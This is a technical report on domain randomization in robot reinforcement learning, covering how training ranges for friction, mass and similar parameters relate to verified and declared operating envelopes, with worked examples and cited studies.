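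The same configuration could also simulate a different robot after a routine software update. Until April 2026, mjlab set certain joint properties to zero if engineers left them out of the motor settings, even when the robot's model file contained other values. It now keeps the model's values. An earlier release fixed an error that made randomized motor force limits drift after repeated draws.

### Why engineers randomize a value

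The entries also serve different purposes. Some represent real variation in the world, some represent uncertainty about the robot, and some add noise to cover errors in the simulator. This classification is an inference from the reasons given in the frameworks' documentation. The entries have no field for purpose, and one range can serve several purposes.

A range that covers real variation, such as wet patches, changing loads or people bumping into the robot, can be read directly as an operating condition once an engineer has worked out the contact friction. LeggedGym-Ex comes close to deriving ranges from an ODD. It recommends that engineers first document the expected terrain, payloads, disturbances and surface conditions, then choose ranges to match. It suggests friction between 0.4 and 0.8 for smooth indoor floors, and between 0.3 and 1.5 for a mixture of indoor and outdoor surfaces.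 However, the indoor range excludes polished floors, for which LeggedGym-Ex estimates a friction of 0.2.

The inspection robot's joint and center-of-mass entries mostly represent uncertainty about the robot. A particular robot has one center of mass at any time, but the engineers don't know exactly where it is. Genesis World advises randomizing what they can't measure and centering each range on their best estimate. If they later measured the center of mass precisely, they could narrow the range or delete it. The narrower range would reflect better knowledge of the robot, not a change in where it can walk. Outside training, the joint entry is most useful as a maintenance tolerance, since a technician could check that each joint is within 0.57 degrees of its correct calibration.

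Noise that covers simulator errors is the least like an operating condition. If the real robot shakes but the simulated one didn't, LeggedGym-Ex suggests randomizing joint properties and the motor gains, which determine how strongly a motor pulls toward its target position. It also suggests widening the ranges by 20% to 50% if a policy works in simulation but fails on the robot. A 50% expansion turns an indoor friction range of 0.4–0.8 into 0.3–0.9. The factory's floors haven't changed, and the extra width may only compensate for the simulator's rigid feet, so the new lower limit doesn't mean the robot is approved for wetter floors.

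A range is especially hard to interpret when it serves several purposes. LeggedGym-Ex recommends varying the mass of a 15 kg robot's body by up to 1 kg in either direction to cover payloads, different batteries and errors in the model. If the model is already 0.6 kg too light, the range leaves room for a payload of only 0.4 kg. A reader who took the range as a 1 kg payload limit could then load the robot beyond the masses used in training.

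### Ranges that change during training

Engineers may also change the ranges during a run. A policy that faces every difficulty from the start may never learn to walk, so LeggedGym-Ex recommends widening the ranges in phases, a schedule called a curriculum. Friction runs from 0.8 to 1.0 for the first 500 rounds of training, from 0.5 to 1.25 for the next 500, and from 0.3 to 1.5 after that. The final friction range is six times as wide as the first, so a record of only the first phase's settings would badly understate the trained region.

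Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, automate the schedule for a robot arm that uses camera images. Their program tests the policy at regular intervals and starts randomization only when the success rate reaches a threshold. From then on, the ranges grow toward limits that the engineers have set in advance. After $T$ episodes, those limits have a weight of

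$$w(T) = 1 - \lambda^{T}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls the speed. With $\lambda = 0.999$, for example, the weight reaches one half after about 693 episodes. If training ended then, the policy would never have met the more extreme values in the configuration. If it never reached the success threshold, it would have trained without any of this randomization.

In those schedules, the engineers choose the final limits. OpenAI removed that choice in 2019, when it introduced automatic domain randomization to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Each parameter starts at a single value. From time to time, the program fixes one parameter at the edge of its current range, draws the others as usual, and records the policy's performance. The edge moves outward by a fixed step if average performance is above an upper threshold, and back in if it is below a lower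 one. The method is still in use, and NVIDIA's *Streamline Robot Learning with Whole-Body Control and Enhanced Teleoperation* lists it among the training examples in Isaac Lab 2.3.

For the inspection robot, the initial file might contain a friction of 0.8, a step of 0.05 and the two thresholds. One run could end with a range of 0.35 to 1.10, while a second run from the same file could reach a lower limit of only 0.45 because its policy learned a different gait. These limits would reflect performance in simulation, whereas limits chosen by hand might not. But they would appear only in the run's logs or saved state, and the engineers would need the limits from the same point in training as the installed policy. If they installed a network saved halfway through training, the final ranges would overstate the conditions it had trained on.

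## Does the trained region match the conditions in which the policy works?

The trained region only loosely matches the conditions in which the policy works. A policy can fail in conditions it trained on and work in conditions that were never simulated. Engineers therefore can't infer the limits of safe use from the randomization ranges, even once they know what a friction value means in their simulator.

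### Four sets of conditions

People can easily confuse four sets of conditions:

- The trained region is the set of parameter combinations the policy could meet in training.
- The verified region is the set of conditions in which tests separate from training showed that the policy meets its requirements.
- The declared envelope is the set of real-world conditions in which the developer states that people may use the policy.
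- The encountered conditions are those the robot actually meets in operation.

Suppose the inspection robot trained on flat, rigid floors, with friction coefficients between foot and floor from 0.3 to 1.2 and payloads from 0 to 5 kg. Its developers declare that it can work on any level floor in one hall, dry or slightly damp, with a payload of up to 4 kg. The table sorts five hypothetical conditions.

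| Condition | Trained | Verified | Declared | Encountered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh oil near a press, friction 0.35, 2 kg payload | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Dry concrete, 6 kg payload | No | Yes | No | No |
| Damp concrete, friction 0.5, 4 kg payload | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Soft rubber mat, 2 kg payload | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rough new concrete, friction 1.1, 2 kg payload | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

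Each set contains a condition that each of the others lacks. In one test, the developers overloaded the robot with 6 kg, and it walked well. The mat counts as a level floor, so the declaration covers it, but the simulator had only rigid floors and nobody thought to test a soft one. The damp floor with a full load is probably the easiest problem to miss, because it lies inside both the training ranges and the declaration and lacks only a successful test.

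The definitions suggest a rule for safe use, though this is an inference and not a published requirement:

$$\text{encountered conditions} \subseteq \text{declared envelope} \subseteq \text{verified region}$$

The robot should operate only in declared conditions, except during the short time it needs to respond to an ODD exit, and developers should declare only conditions in which tests have shown that the policy works. The trained region isn't part of this rule because training produces the policy, but tests have to establish where it works.

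### An aircraft's take-off envelope

Aviation engineers have drawn similar distinctions for machine learning. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) start from the operational domain of a whole system, meaning all the foreseeable conditions it must work in. Engineers then allocate parts of this domain to the system's components, giving each its own ODD. A trained model's ODD can equal the system's domain, exceed it to make the model more robust, or cover only the part for which a model is feasible.

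Their example is an aircraft's flight envelope, with two parameters: altitude and Mach number, which is speed relative to the speed of sound. The component that handles take-off consists of a trained model and the software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. The component's specified ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Engineers have too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model for them, so they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level. The component has to handle lower airports another way, for instance by switching to a conventional function.

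Once the aircraft go into service, heavy cargo planes often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Unless the engineers meant to exclude cargo planes, they have missed a requirement, and the ODD "as operated" extends to Mach 0.5.

The specified ODD resembles a declared envelope, and the ODD as operated reflects the conditions encountered. The model's own ODD is broader than a trained region because it also includes data that the model never saw in training but has to handle. The two changes to the limits also came about differently. The engineers knew about the gap below sea level and could plan for it, but they discovered the gap above Mach 0.4 only from experience.

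Kaakai and colleagues also classify individual points. An edge case has exactly one parameter at its limit. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but an ordinary point for the component, whose altitude limit is 1,300 feet lower. A corner case has several parameters at their limits together. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is a corner case in the component's ODD, but it lies outside the model's.

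Some corners can't occur. An aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet would need a runway at that altitude, and none exists. Randomization ranges can also allow impossible combinations, such as dynamic friction higher than static friction. The tutorial *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong invariances, so that it ignores differences that matter.

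Novelty is the category that matters most for the soft mat. A novelty point lies inside the ODD as the engineers described it, but would lie outside it if they had included one more parameter. In the aviation example, they left out air temperature, which affects the Mach number. As a result, the model responds to a take-off at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet in a way that suits Mach 0.225. Checking the limits doesn't reveal the problem, because both listed parameters are within them.

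Monitoring during operation may not catch novel inputs either. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if engineers could detect such an input, they would already have included the relevant feature in the ODD. Sometimes the model's output falls outside its normal range, and a monitor can react to that. Otherwise, engineers need to identify the right parameters during design.

### Failures inside the trained region

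The earlier example of a policy that falls on slippery floors also shows how an average can hide a failure. Suppose the simulator now draws friction uniformly from 0.3 to 1.2, and the policy always falls when friction is below 0.327 but never otherwise. The share of episodes that end in a fall is

$$\frac{0.327 - 0.3}{1.2 - 0.3} = 0.03$$

so the policy succeeds 97% of the time. Engineers who look only at the average see an excellent policy. The factory doesn't draw its floors uniformly, however. If the robot's route crosses an oily patch with a friction of 0.32, it falls on every round.

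*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI for robots, recommends reporting results for groups of conditions as well as the average. If the engineers here split the range into nine equal bands, they would see a success rate of 73% in the lowest band and 100% in the rest.

Combinations of parameters are harder to check this way. Suppose a configuration has eight independent parameters, and the hardest conditions for each lie in one tenth of its range. All eight fall in their hardest tenth with a probability of

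$$0.1^{8} = 10^{-8}$$

or once in 100 million draws. Training runs are rarely that long. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, trained a humanoid robot's policies for 983 million control steps each, which is enough for about 393,000 full-length episodes of 20 seconds. With one draw per episode, a run of that length would have about a 1 in 250 chance of including the hard corner even once. Episodes that end early in a fall would allow more draws, but not hundreds of times more.

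With eight parameters, 83% of draws have at least one value in the top or bottom tenth of its range. The policy therefore trains often with one parameter near its limit, but almost never with all eight near their limits at once. It may still cope with that combination because it has learned from milder ones, but failures there barely affect the average that training optimizes, so training does little to correct them.

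In a real factory, extremes may occur together more often than they would if each parameter were drawn independently. An old robot is likely to have worn feet, loose joints and a weak battery at the same time, and it may carry a newer, heavier instrument.

Even a single range doesn't show how often each condition occurs in training. Isaac Lab keeps dynamic friction from exceeding static friction by lowering the dynamic value to the static one whenever it is higher. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) notes that if both values come from the same range, this happens in half of all draws, so half of the simulated floors have equal static and dynamic friction. The bicycle's engineers avoided this by drawing dynamic friction first and then choosing a static value above it.

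A policy can fail even within the ranges it was trained on. Cha and colleagues tested a conventionally randomized policy in 2,048 simulated environments, using the same ranges as in training. It succeeded in 94.1% of them and failed in the other 120.

### Success outside the trained region

A policy usually keeps working just outside the range it was trained on. The inspection robot's network receives no friction value, and its sensor readings are nearly the same on a floor with a friction of 0.29 as on one with 0.30, so a policy that works well at 0.30 will usually work at 0.29.

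How far a model keeps working outside its training range depends on the parameter. *Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras* (2026) tests a vision model well beyond its training ranges, scoring it by the overlap between its output and the correct answer, where 1 is perfect. Errors in the assumed camera pose at four times the training level lowered the score only from 0.912 to 0.873. Camera position had a larger effect. Training covered positions up to 2.0 meters from the center, and the score was still 0.88 at 2.5 meters, but it fell to 0.48 at 3.0 meters. Testing only at 2.5 meters might have missed this effect of distance.

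When Cha and colleagues widened all the ranges by 10%, the conventional policy's success rate fell from 94.1% to 89.5%. Their own method varies the control delay and adds disturbances to the simulated joints, generated by small neural networks with random weights. It doesn't randomize friction, mass or joint damping, yet the resulting policy succeeded in 99.7% of tests across the conventional policy's ranges and in 98.4% after the extension. Judging by its configuration, the trained region would have a single friction value, although this policy handled varied friction better than the conventional policy, which had trained on it.

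They then had the real robot, which is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg, walk on a gym mat 6 cm thick. Neither method had varied floor softness in training. The conventional policy fell in every version they trained, while every version trained with their method crossed the mat. The absence of floor softness from a training configuration therefore doesn't predict whether the policy will work on a soft floor.

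The trained region is hard to interpret for a parameter that engineers never varied. If the simulator used one perfectly rigid floor, the region contains only that value. A restrictive reading would exclude every real floor, since all of them give a little, while a permissive reading would allow floors as soft as mattresses. The robot may still encounter soft floors in the factory even if softness isn't in the configuration, so someone has to decide separately whether the parameter matters, and then test it or exclude it.

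### What theory guarantees

Theory does offer some guarantees for domain randomization, and they show why being inside the ranges isn't enough. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* bounds the sim-to-real gap in the theorists' sense, as the reward lost relative to the best real-world policy. In an episode of $H$ steps, the worst possible loss is $H$. The main results rest on four assumptions:

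- The real world behaves exactly like one of the randomized simulators.
- In every simulator, the robot can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average, if it acts well.
- Training finds the policy with the highest average reward when every simulator is equally likely.
- The policy can remember everything it has observed in the episode.

If there are $M$ simulators, the gap is at most

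$$\text{Gap} = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^{3} H \log(MH)}\right)$$

where $O$ means "up to a constant factor". The bound grows roughly with the square root of $H$, so an episode four times as long only about doubles it, and the loss per step shrinks. If every pair of simulators also differs clearly in at least one situation, the bound grows only with powers of the logarithm of $H$. Without that condition, no policy can avoid a loss of the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$ on every set of simulators.

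These results require a policy with memory, which can infer which simulator it is in and adapt. The inspection robot might detect that its feet are slipping more than expected and shorten its steps. A policy without memory has to use the same responses on every floor, so its loss can grow in proportion to the length of the episode.

The proof also shows that a policy with a low average loss can still do badly in one simulator. Suppose some policy loses at most $C$ in each of the $M$ simulators. The trained policy has the lowest average loss, so its average is also at most $C$. Losses can't be negative, so its loss in any single simulator is at most $M \times C$. The factor of $M$ covers the case where the policy has zero loss in every simulator except one, which could be the one that matches the real world.

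A friction range contains infinitely many values, so it needs a different bound. The new assumption is that performance changes smoothly between simulators close to the real world. For a small distance $\epsilon$,

$$\text{Gap} = O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e H \log(H \cdot N)}}{\nu_\epsilon} + L\epsilon\right)$$

Here $d_e$ and $N$ measure the complexity of the set of simulators, and $L$ is how fast performance can change with distance. The important term is $\nu_\epsilon$, the probability of drawing a simulator within distance $\epsilon$ of the real world. Because $\nu_\epsilon$ is in the denominator, the guarantee weakens as conditions close to the real world's become rarer in training.

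In the eight-parameter example, suppose the real conditions lie in the hard corner and only simulators in that corner resemble them. Then $\nu_\epsilon$ is at most one in 100 million. Even if all the other factors equaled 1, the bound would fall below the worst possible loss only for episodes of more than $10^{16}$ steps. At 50 steps a second, that is over six million years. The theory therefore offers no useful assurance in that corner, although the policy may still work there, since the bound is only an upper limit.

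The assumptions also fit walking robots badly. A robot that falls and can't get up can't return to its other states, which violates the assumption about $D$. Without that assumption, the loss can be proportional to $H$, the worst possible order of magnitude. Real training doesn't reliably find the best policy either. A bound on lost reward also doesn't limit how often the robot falls, because a fall near the end of an episode might reduce the reward only slightly and still break the robot.

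### Do wider ranges work better?

If the trained region determined where a policy works, widening the ranges to cover the target conditions should help consistently. It doesn't.

An early experiment showed that the choice of distribution can greatly affect performance. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, trained simulated robots in one simulator and tested them in another, which stood in for the real world. Each parameter had a Gaussian distribution. A search program set the center and spread by repeatedly training a policy, measuring its performance in the target simulator and adjusting the distribution. Over five runs, performance averaged 102% higher than with the default distribution for a one-legged robot and 80% higher for a two-legged one. The program could change the centers as well as the spreads, so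 the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of width. It also selected distributions by the resulting performance, so they don't necessarily match the target's true parameters.

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, tested range width more directly, though only in simulation. They trained three algorithms on 18 control tasks at five levels of randomization, from none to "extensive". For friction, the narrow level covered 0.7 to 1.3 times the normal value and the extensive level covered 0.3 to 2 times. They tested the policies in fixed sets of 15 environments. One set shifted all five parameters (mass, damping, motor strength, friction and length) to values outside the narrow ranges but inside those of the two widest levels.

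The two widest levels of randomization did not consistently beat the narrower ones, even though only they fully covered the test conditions. On a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, narrow randomization worked well despite never including those conditions. Broader randomization made performance worse for several combinations of algorithm and task. Hamed and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between coverage and effective learning, partly because broader ranges give the policy less experience of any one region.

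If the five parameters are drawn independently and uniformly from the published ranges, all five land in the shifted test region in about 3% of draws at the second-widest level and only 0.2% at the widest, even though the widest level includes the test conditions. *Physical AI* makes the general point that a range containing the true value is of little use if training almost never samples near it.

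Training on a moderately wider range than the test range can still help on real hardware. In *AffordSim*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on simulated demonstrations and tested them on a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. The banana's starting position varied within a 10 cm window in every test, while the training window ranged from zero to 30 cm. The most successful policy, Pi 0.5, is a general-purpose model that takes camera images and written instructions.

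| Training window | Demonstrations | Real-world success of Pi 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 10% |
| 10 cm | 300 | 30% |
| 15 cm | 675 | 40% |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 50% |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 40% |

Training on a 20 cm window, twice the width needed, gave the best result, and training on exactly the test window did worse. However, each setting had only 10 trials, so the drop from 50% to 40% amounts to one trial. Wider windows also came with more demonstrations, which may explain some of the improvement. The safest conclusion is that the best training window needn't match the conditions of use. Treating the 20 cm window as a deployment limit would also overlook that the policy failed half the time within 10 cm.

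Very wide ranges can change what the policy learns to do. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg with a 15 kg payload and, separately, on a floor with a friction of 0.25. Both conditions were outside their narrow training ranges (payloads up to 3 kg, friction down to 0.4) but inside their wide ones (payloads up to 20 kg, friction down to 0.05). The table gives the share of 10-second walking commands that the robot completed in simulation, averaged over three training runs.

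| Training method | 15 kg payload | Friction of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Wide ranges | 0% | 0% |
| Wide ranges, plus estimating conditions from recent sensor readings | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator fitted to data from the test condition | 96% | 0% |
| Narrow ranges, then further training in a model learned from such data | 97% | 99% |

The policy trained with wide randomization ranges stayed stable by crouching and walking on its knees. Dai and colleagues counted this as failure because they required upright walking. An operator who only needed the robot not to fall might have accepted it. A verified region therefore depends on the requirements as well as the policy, and a claim that states the conditions without the requirements is incomplete.

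The third method used the same wide ranges but estimated the current conditions from recent readings, and it completed most commands. This fits the theory's emphasis on memory, although the methods may also differ in other parts of their design. The fourth method failed on the slippery floor because its program estimated the friction as 0.89 when the true value was 0.25.

Simulation results from outside the randomization ranges didn't carry over to the real robot. The policy trained with narrow ranges completed about half of its commands on the slippery simulated floor, but it failed all five real trials on an oiled plastic sheet and all five with the payload. After further training on about 30 minutes of real data for each condition, the policy succeeded in all five trials on oil and four of five with the payload. It could then work in both conditions, even though the original randomization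 ranges excluded them.

Some ranges may not matter at all. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, randomizing the motor gains gave no clear benefit in real runs. Someone reading the configuration cannot tell such a range from one that the robot's balance depends on.

### Motions that only work in simulation

Two policies can also have identical randization ranges when only one is fit for a real robot. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained several walking policies for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. All the policies used the same simulator, terrains and randomization configuration, which included friction from 0.5 to 1.25. The main version also had operational limits on joint torque, speed and acceleration, on sudden changes in commands, and on body tilt. When the policy exceeded a limit in training, the reward for that step and the rewards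 that followed counted for less.

Without these limits, the policy learned to exploit inaccuracies in the simulator. It still made progress over rough terrain, but it exceeded its most frequently violated limit in 53.4% of control steps, compared with 0.5% for the main version. Replacing the limits with ordinary reward penalties helped, but that policy still broke the torque limit about 15 times as often as the main version did.

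A reviewer who compared only the randomization ranges would find no difference between these policies. The ranges describe the robot's surroundings and parts of its body, while the limits describe what the robot may do. An ODD can include both. Kaakai and colleagues list operational parameters, such as an aircraft's speed and pitch, alongside environmental ones, and add system health as a third group.

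Kordos and colleagues also compared two policies with operational limits, one with an additional penalty for using energy and one without. In simulation, the policy without the penalty crossed harder terrain. On the real robot, both succeeded in all five trials on flat ground. But on a course with a 10 cm platform, a 20 cm platform and a downward ramp, the policy without the penalty failed all five trials, while the one with the penalty succeeded in four.

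The two policies' gaits probably explain the difference. The policy without the energy penalty bounded along and spent about a quarter of its time with no foot on the ground, which left little margin for timing errors. The energy-saving policy always kept at least one foot down. To check this explanation, Kordos and colleagues added a 20-millisecond control delay in simulation. The typical error in walking speed rose from 0.19 to 0.26 meters per second for the energy-saving policy, and from 0.17 to 0.47 for the bounding one. Both had been trained with the same randomization ranges, which included no such delay, so no one could have told from the configuration which policy would tolerate it.

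## What is lost when the ranges stay in training code?

A policy can run on a robot without its randomization ranges. The robot's software has to give the network its inputs in the right order and turn its outputs into motor commands, and neither task uses the friction values from training. The tools that move policies from simulation to robots therefore mainly handle inputs and outputs. The ranges either stay in the training code or travel in a file that the robot's software uses mainly for other things. The robot walks the same way with or without the ranges, but without them the people who operate, update or investigate it have less information about where it should work.

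### What reaches the robot

Isaac Lab saves two settings files with each training run. According to NVIDIA's *Deploying Policies in Isaac Sim*, agent.yaml describes the neural network and env.yaml describes the environment and the robot. NVIDIA's example is a policy that makes a Unitree H1 humanoid robot walk on flat ground. Its env.yaml includes the simulator's time step, the stiffness of each joint, the noise on the sensor readings and the range of speed commands.

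NVIDIA's example shows no friction or mass ranges. But NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* places randomization in an optional part of the environment's configuration, so env.yaml should contain the ranges for any run that used them.

The software that runs the policy reads other parts of the file, such as joint stiffness and force limits. Mistakes in these settings are easy to notice. NVIDIA shows a four-legged robot that falls over because its joint commands are in the wrong order. A wrong friction range would not cause this kind of failure, because the running policy never uses it.

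Engineers can also package a policy for use outside Isaac Lab. NVIDIA's *IO Descriptors 101* covers input-output descriptors, which are files that list a network's inputs and outputs. NVIDIA's *Exporting Policies with LEAPP* describes a tool that exports the network along with the calculations around it. Bellicoso and Wollschläger's *Exploy* (2026) presents a similar tool from the RAI Institute, a robotics research organization.

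| Format | Main contents | Randomization ranges | What runs or reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| env.yaml | Settings for the simulated environment and the robot | Probably included | Robot software reads joint settings, time steps and scaling factors |
| Input-output descriptors | Order, units and scaling of inputs and outputs, joint parameters, time steps | Not among the listed contents | External tools use it to connect the network to a robot |
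| LEAPP export | Network, surrounding calculations, starting values, a description of how the parts connect | Not among the listed contents | Isaac Lab can run it in simulation, and other NVIDIA software can run it on robots |
| Exploy export | Network and surrounding calculations in a single file | Not among the listed contents | A controller program runs it on the robot |

The descriptor for a robot's speed, for example, gives the unit (meters per second) and the axes, but not the speeds at which the policy trained. NVIDIA's command for creating a descriptor after training takes the task's name as input, not the trained network. If engineers have edited the task since training, the descriptor would presumably describe the edited version.

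LEAPP includes a check that the exported policy matches the original. It replays data from a short simulated run, five steps by default, and compares the outputs. For a walking policy that runs 50 times a second, five steps cover a tenth of a second. NVIDIA recommends the check for catching conversion errors, which it can do well, but it can't show how the policy behaves on a slippery floor.

Exploy exports the "environment logic", Bellicoso and Wollschläger's term for the calculations that turn the robot's state into network inputs and the network's outputs into motor commands. The term does not cover randomization, and RAI Institute's *Isaac Lab Framework* lists export functions for commands, sensor data, joint data, motor gains and memory, but none for randomization.

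These omissions are in a sense deliberate. According to NVIDIA's *LEAPP*, other systems should be able to use an exported policy without understanding the original training project. This is convenient for the engineers who install the policy, but it also means they may never see the configuration that produced it.

### Which floors are supported?

Few sources discuss the consequences, so the cases below are inferences from how the tools work. Suppose a shift supervisor wants to extend the inspection robot's route into a packing hall with a polished floor. The robot walks well on concrete, and nothing in the exported package rules out the new floor. The robot trained on friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.2, while a polished floor's may be about 0.2, and the supervisor might not learn of this mismatch until the robot falls.

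Opening env.yaml wouldn't help the supervisor much. The file contains the friction range, but the supervisor would also need to know how the simulator combines foot and floor friction, and then measure the friction of the hall floor. The range also wouldn't show whether anyone had tested the robot near the lower limit. An operator needs an instruction such as "do not use on polished floors", and only someone with the training settings and the test results can write it.

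Some robot software does check a training range. NVIDIA's *isaac_manipulator_ur_dnn_policy* runs a policy that inserts gears with a robot arm. Before running the network, it checks whether the target position lies within the training distribution and prints a warning if it doesn't. This check is easy because the target position is already one of the policy's inputs.

The arm's starting position matters too. The arm has six joints and can reach a given gripper pose in eight ways, but the policy was trained starting from only some of them. NVIDIA leaves the user to check that the arm is close to a listed home position. Floor friction would be harder to check than either, because the inspection robot has no sensor that measures it directly.

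### Updates that look routine

Suppose the inspection robot's engineers want a faster gait on dry concrete, so they raise the lower friction limit from 0.3 to 0.5 and retrain the policy. The new network has the same inputs, outputs and size, so its descriptor is identical and it passes the same export check. The factory installs it as a routine update. The robot walks faster for several weeks, then falls on an oily patch that it used to cross with the old policy.

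Users may learn little from an update about what changed in a policy. For example, *isaac_ros_manipulation_dnn_policy Assets* (2026), an entry in NVIDIA's public catalog, lists three versions of a package of gear-insertion policies, released between May and September 2026. It gives each version's number, size and date, and whether NVIDIA has signed and scanned the files. The package description names the gripper for each policy but no operating conditions. A signature helps a user confirm that the files are genuine, but it doesn't show whether NVIDIA retrained a policy or changed its randomization ranges between versions.

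Engineers could also install a policy trained on narrower ranges by accident. The script that plays a policy back in simulation can also export it. By default, this script loads the latest network from the latest training run, according to NVIDIA's *Training a Reach Policy for Real Robot Deployment*. If the latest run was a quick experiment on dry floors, an engineer who forgot to name the intended run would export the wrong policy, which would behave normally on a dry test floor.

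A change of simulator is even harder to spot, because the ranges in the code can stay the same while the contact friction they produce changes. In the earlier friction example, switching from averaging the foot and floor values to taking the larger one raised the lowest contact friction from 0.40 to 0.50, so the policy would no longer train on a patch with a contact friction of 0.45.

Engineers can switch physics engines without editing those entries. A June 2026 entry in NVIDIA's *Extensions Changelog* describes a function that sets up whichever engine the user selects with a command-line option. The saved settings may still identify the engine, but a reviewer would have to know that the engine affects what the friction range means.

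### After a fall

When the robot falls near a press, an investigator measures a friction coefficient of 0.35 on the floor. If the developers had declared a minimum of 0.45, the robot had left its ODD before it fell. The investigator would ask why it kept walking, and the remedy might be a better way to detect oil. If they had declared a minimum of 0.3, the policy failed inside its ODD. The investigator would question the tests, and the developers might have to withdraw the policy from every factory that uses it.

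Without a declared envelope, the same measurement supports both accounts. The factory's owner could argue that the robot should have worked at 0.35 because that value lies inside the training range. The developers could reply that the range was a training setting and that they never promised anything about oil.

The investigator would also need to find out which training run produced the installed network. The current code may contain different ranges, so a recorded software version, like the one in cars approved under UN Regulation No. 157, would help only if the developers had kept the configuration for each version.

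Even a copy of env.yaml from the robot may be unreliable evidence, because the file is used for working settings as well as a training record. For one type of gripper, NVIDIA tells users to edit env.yaml by hand and raise the scaling factor for the arm's movements from 0.025 to 0.0325. An investigator therefore could not assume that every number in the file dates from training.

The version of the training framework also matters. In August 2025, NVIDIA fixed an Isaac Lab function that can end a training episode when a joint exceeds its force limit. The old function had the test backwards, so it reported violations when there were none and missed real ones. A task that used this function could have trained differently before and after the fix, even with identical settings.

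### Why is the limit 0.3?

A range doesn't show why its limits were chosen. The inspection robot's lower friction limit of 0.3 might come from a measurement of damp concrete, might include a safety margin, or might be the lowest value at which training still worked. An engineer who wants to raise the limit needs to know the reason for it. Raising it might be harmless if 0.3 was only the lowest value that worked in training, but if it came from damp concrete on the robot's route, raising it would remove from training a condition that the robot meets every week.

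NVIDIA's *Training a Gear Insertion Policy and ROS Deployment* records many of the reasons for its choices in the tutorial text and in code comments. One comment describes a friction of 0.75 as "calibrated to real gear material". The engineers found this value by adjusting the simulation until videos of the real and simulated gears looked alike.

The same tutorial adds between 0.3 and 0.7 newton meters of friction to the arm's joints. NVIDIA chose this range after its measurements showed that the real joints stopped about 0.25 degrees from their commanded positions. Without the added friction, the policy would learn to rely on the joints always reaching their targets.

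A settings file such as env.yaml stores the values from the code but not the comments beside them. A reader would see a gear friction range of 0.75 to 0.75 but could not tell whether the engineers had measured the friction carefully or had just never varied it.

### What developers publish

There doesn't seem to be a survey of how completely developers report their randomization ranges. The table covers only three policies, all from NVIDIA's public tutorials, so it can't represent the industry, and commercial robot makers may well publish less. The sources for the second and third policies include NVIDIA's *Tutorial for Training and Deploying an RL Policy from Isaac Lab* and *Running a Reinforcement Learning Policy through ROS 2 and Isaac Sim*.

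| Policy | Some published training ranges | Limits given to users |
|---|---|---|
| Gear insertion with a UR10e arm | Object positions, camera error, motor gains, joint friction | Position error up to 1 cm, start near the home position, wrist angle between −10 and −50 degrees with one gripper |
| Moving a UR10e arm to a target | Target positions and angles, motor gains, joint friction | Start and target within the training distribution |
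| Walking with an H1 humanoid | Speed commands, sensor noise | Flat ground, no walking backward or sideways, velocities up to 0.75 |

All three policies have some documented limits, but users have to collect them from different places. For the two arm policies, most of the limits appear in troubleshooting advice, which many people read only after something has gone wrong. The walking tutorial gives no limits for floor friction or payload.

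The numbers for gear insertion are also hard to reconcile. In training, NVIDIA adds an error of up to 5 mm along each of three axes to the gear shaft's position. The largest possible combined error is therefore

$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2 + 5^2} \approx 8.7 \text{ mm}$$

The page for users describes the policies as robust to an error of 1 cm, but its closing checklist allows 1.5 cm of error in estimating the position. An error of 1.2 cm would therefore pass the checklist but exceed the stated robustness. The two figures may refer to different releases or to different ways of measuring the error. A single record attached to the policy would resolve the discrepancy.

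Research papers can be more explicit. Dai and colleagues, for example, reported the payload and friction limits of both their narrow and wide ranges, but they had a particular reason to do so because they were comparing randomization methods.

Rabe describes a related gap in machine learning for cars and aircraft. In the doctoral proposal *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (2026), Rabe argues that developers have no systematic way to trace training data to an ODD and back. Rabe's review of development methods found that most research deals with training and verifying models, and much less with specifying the domain or managing the data.

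Rabe proposes describing an ODD as a set of scenarios and linking each scenario to the data points that represent it. A scenario with too few data points reveals a gap in the data, and developers can remove data points that no scenario needs. The planned experiments use recorded driving data, so they don't cover randomization ranges.

The problem also applies to simulation, though this is an inference. A simulator generates the policy's experience during training and normally discards it afterward, so the configuration is the closest thing to a dataset that remains. For the inspection robot, someone should be able to trace "damp concrete" in the declared envelope to the friction entry that covers it. Someone who edits that entry should also be able to trace it back to "damp concrete" and see that the claim needs rechecking.

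### Reasons to leave the ranges in code

Engineers' arguments for keeping ranges in code mostly have to be inferred from how they work. One is that the ranges are tuning values and don't describe the world. NVIDIA's two policies for the UR10e arm support this. The policy for reaching a target trained with up to 0.1 newton meters of added joint friction, while the gear-insertion policy trained with 0.3 to 0.7. The ranges don't overlap, so they can't both be a general description of the arm's joints.

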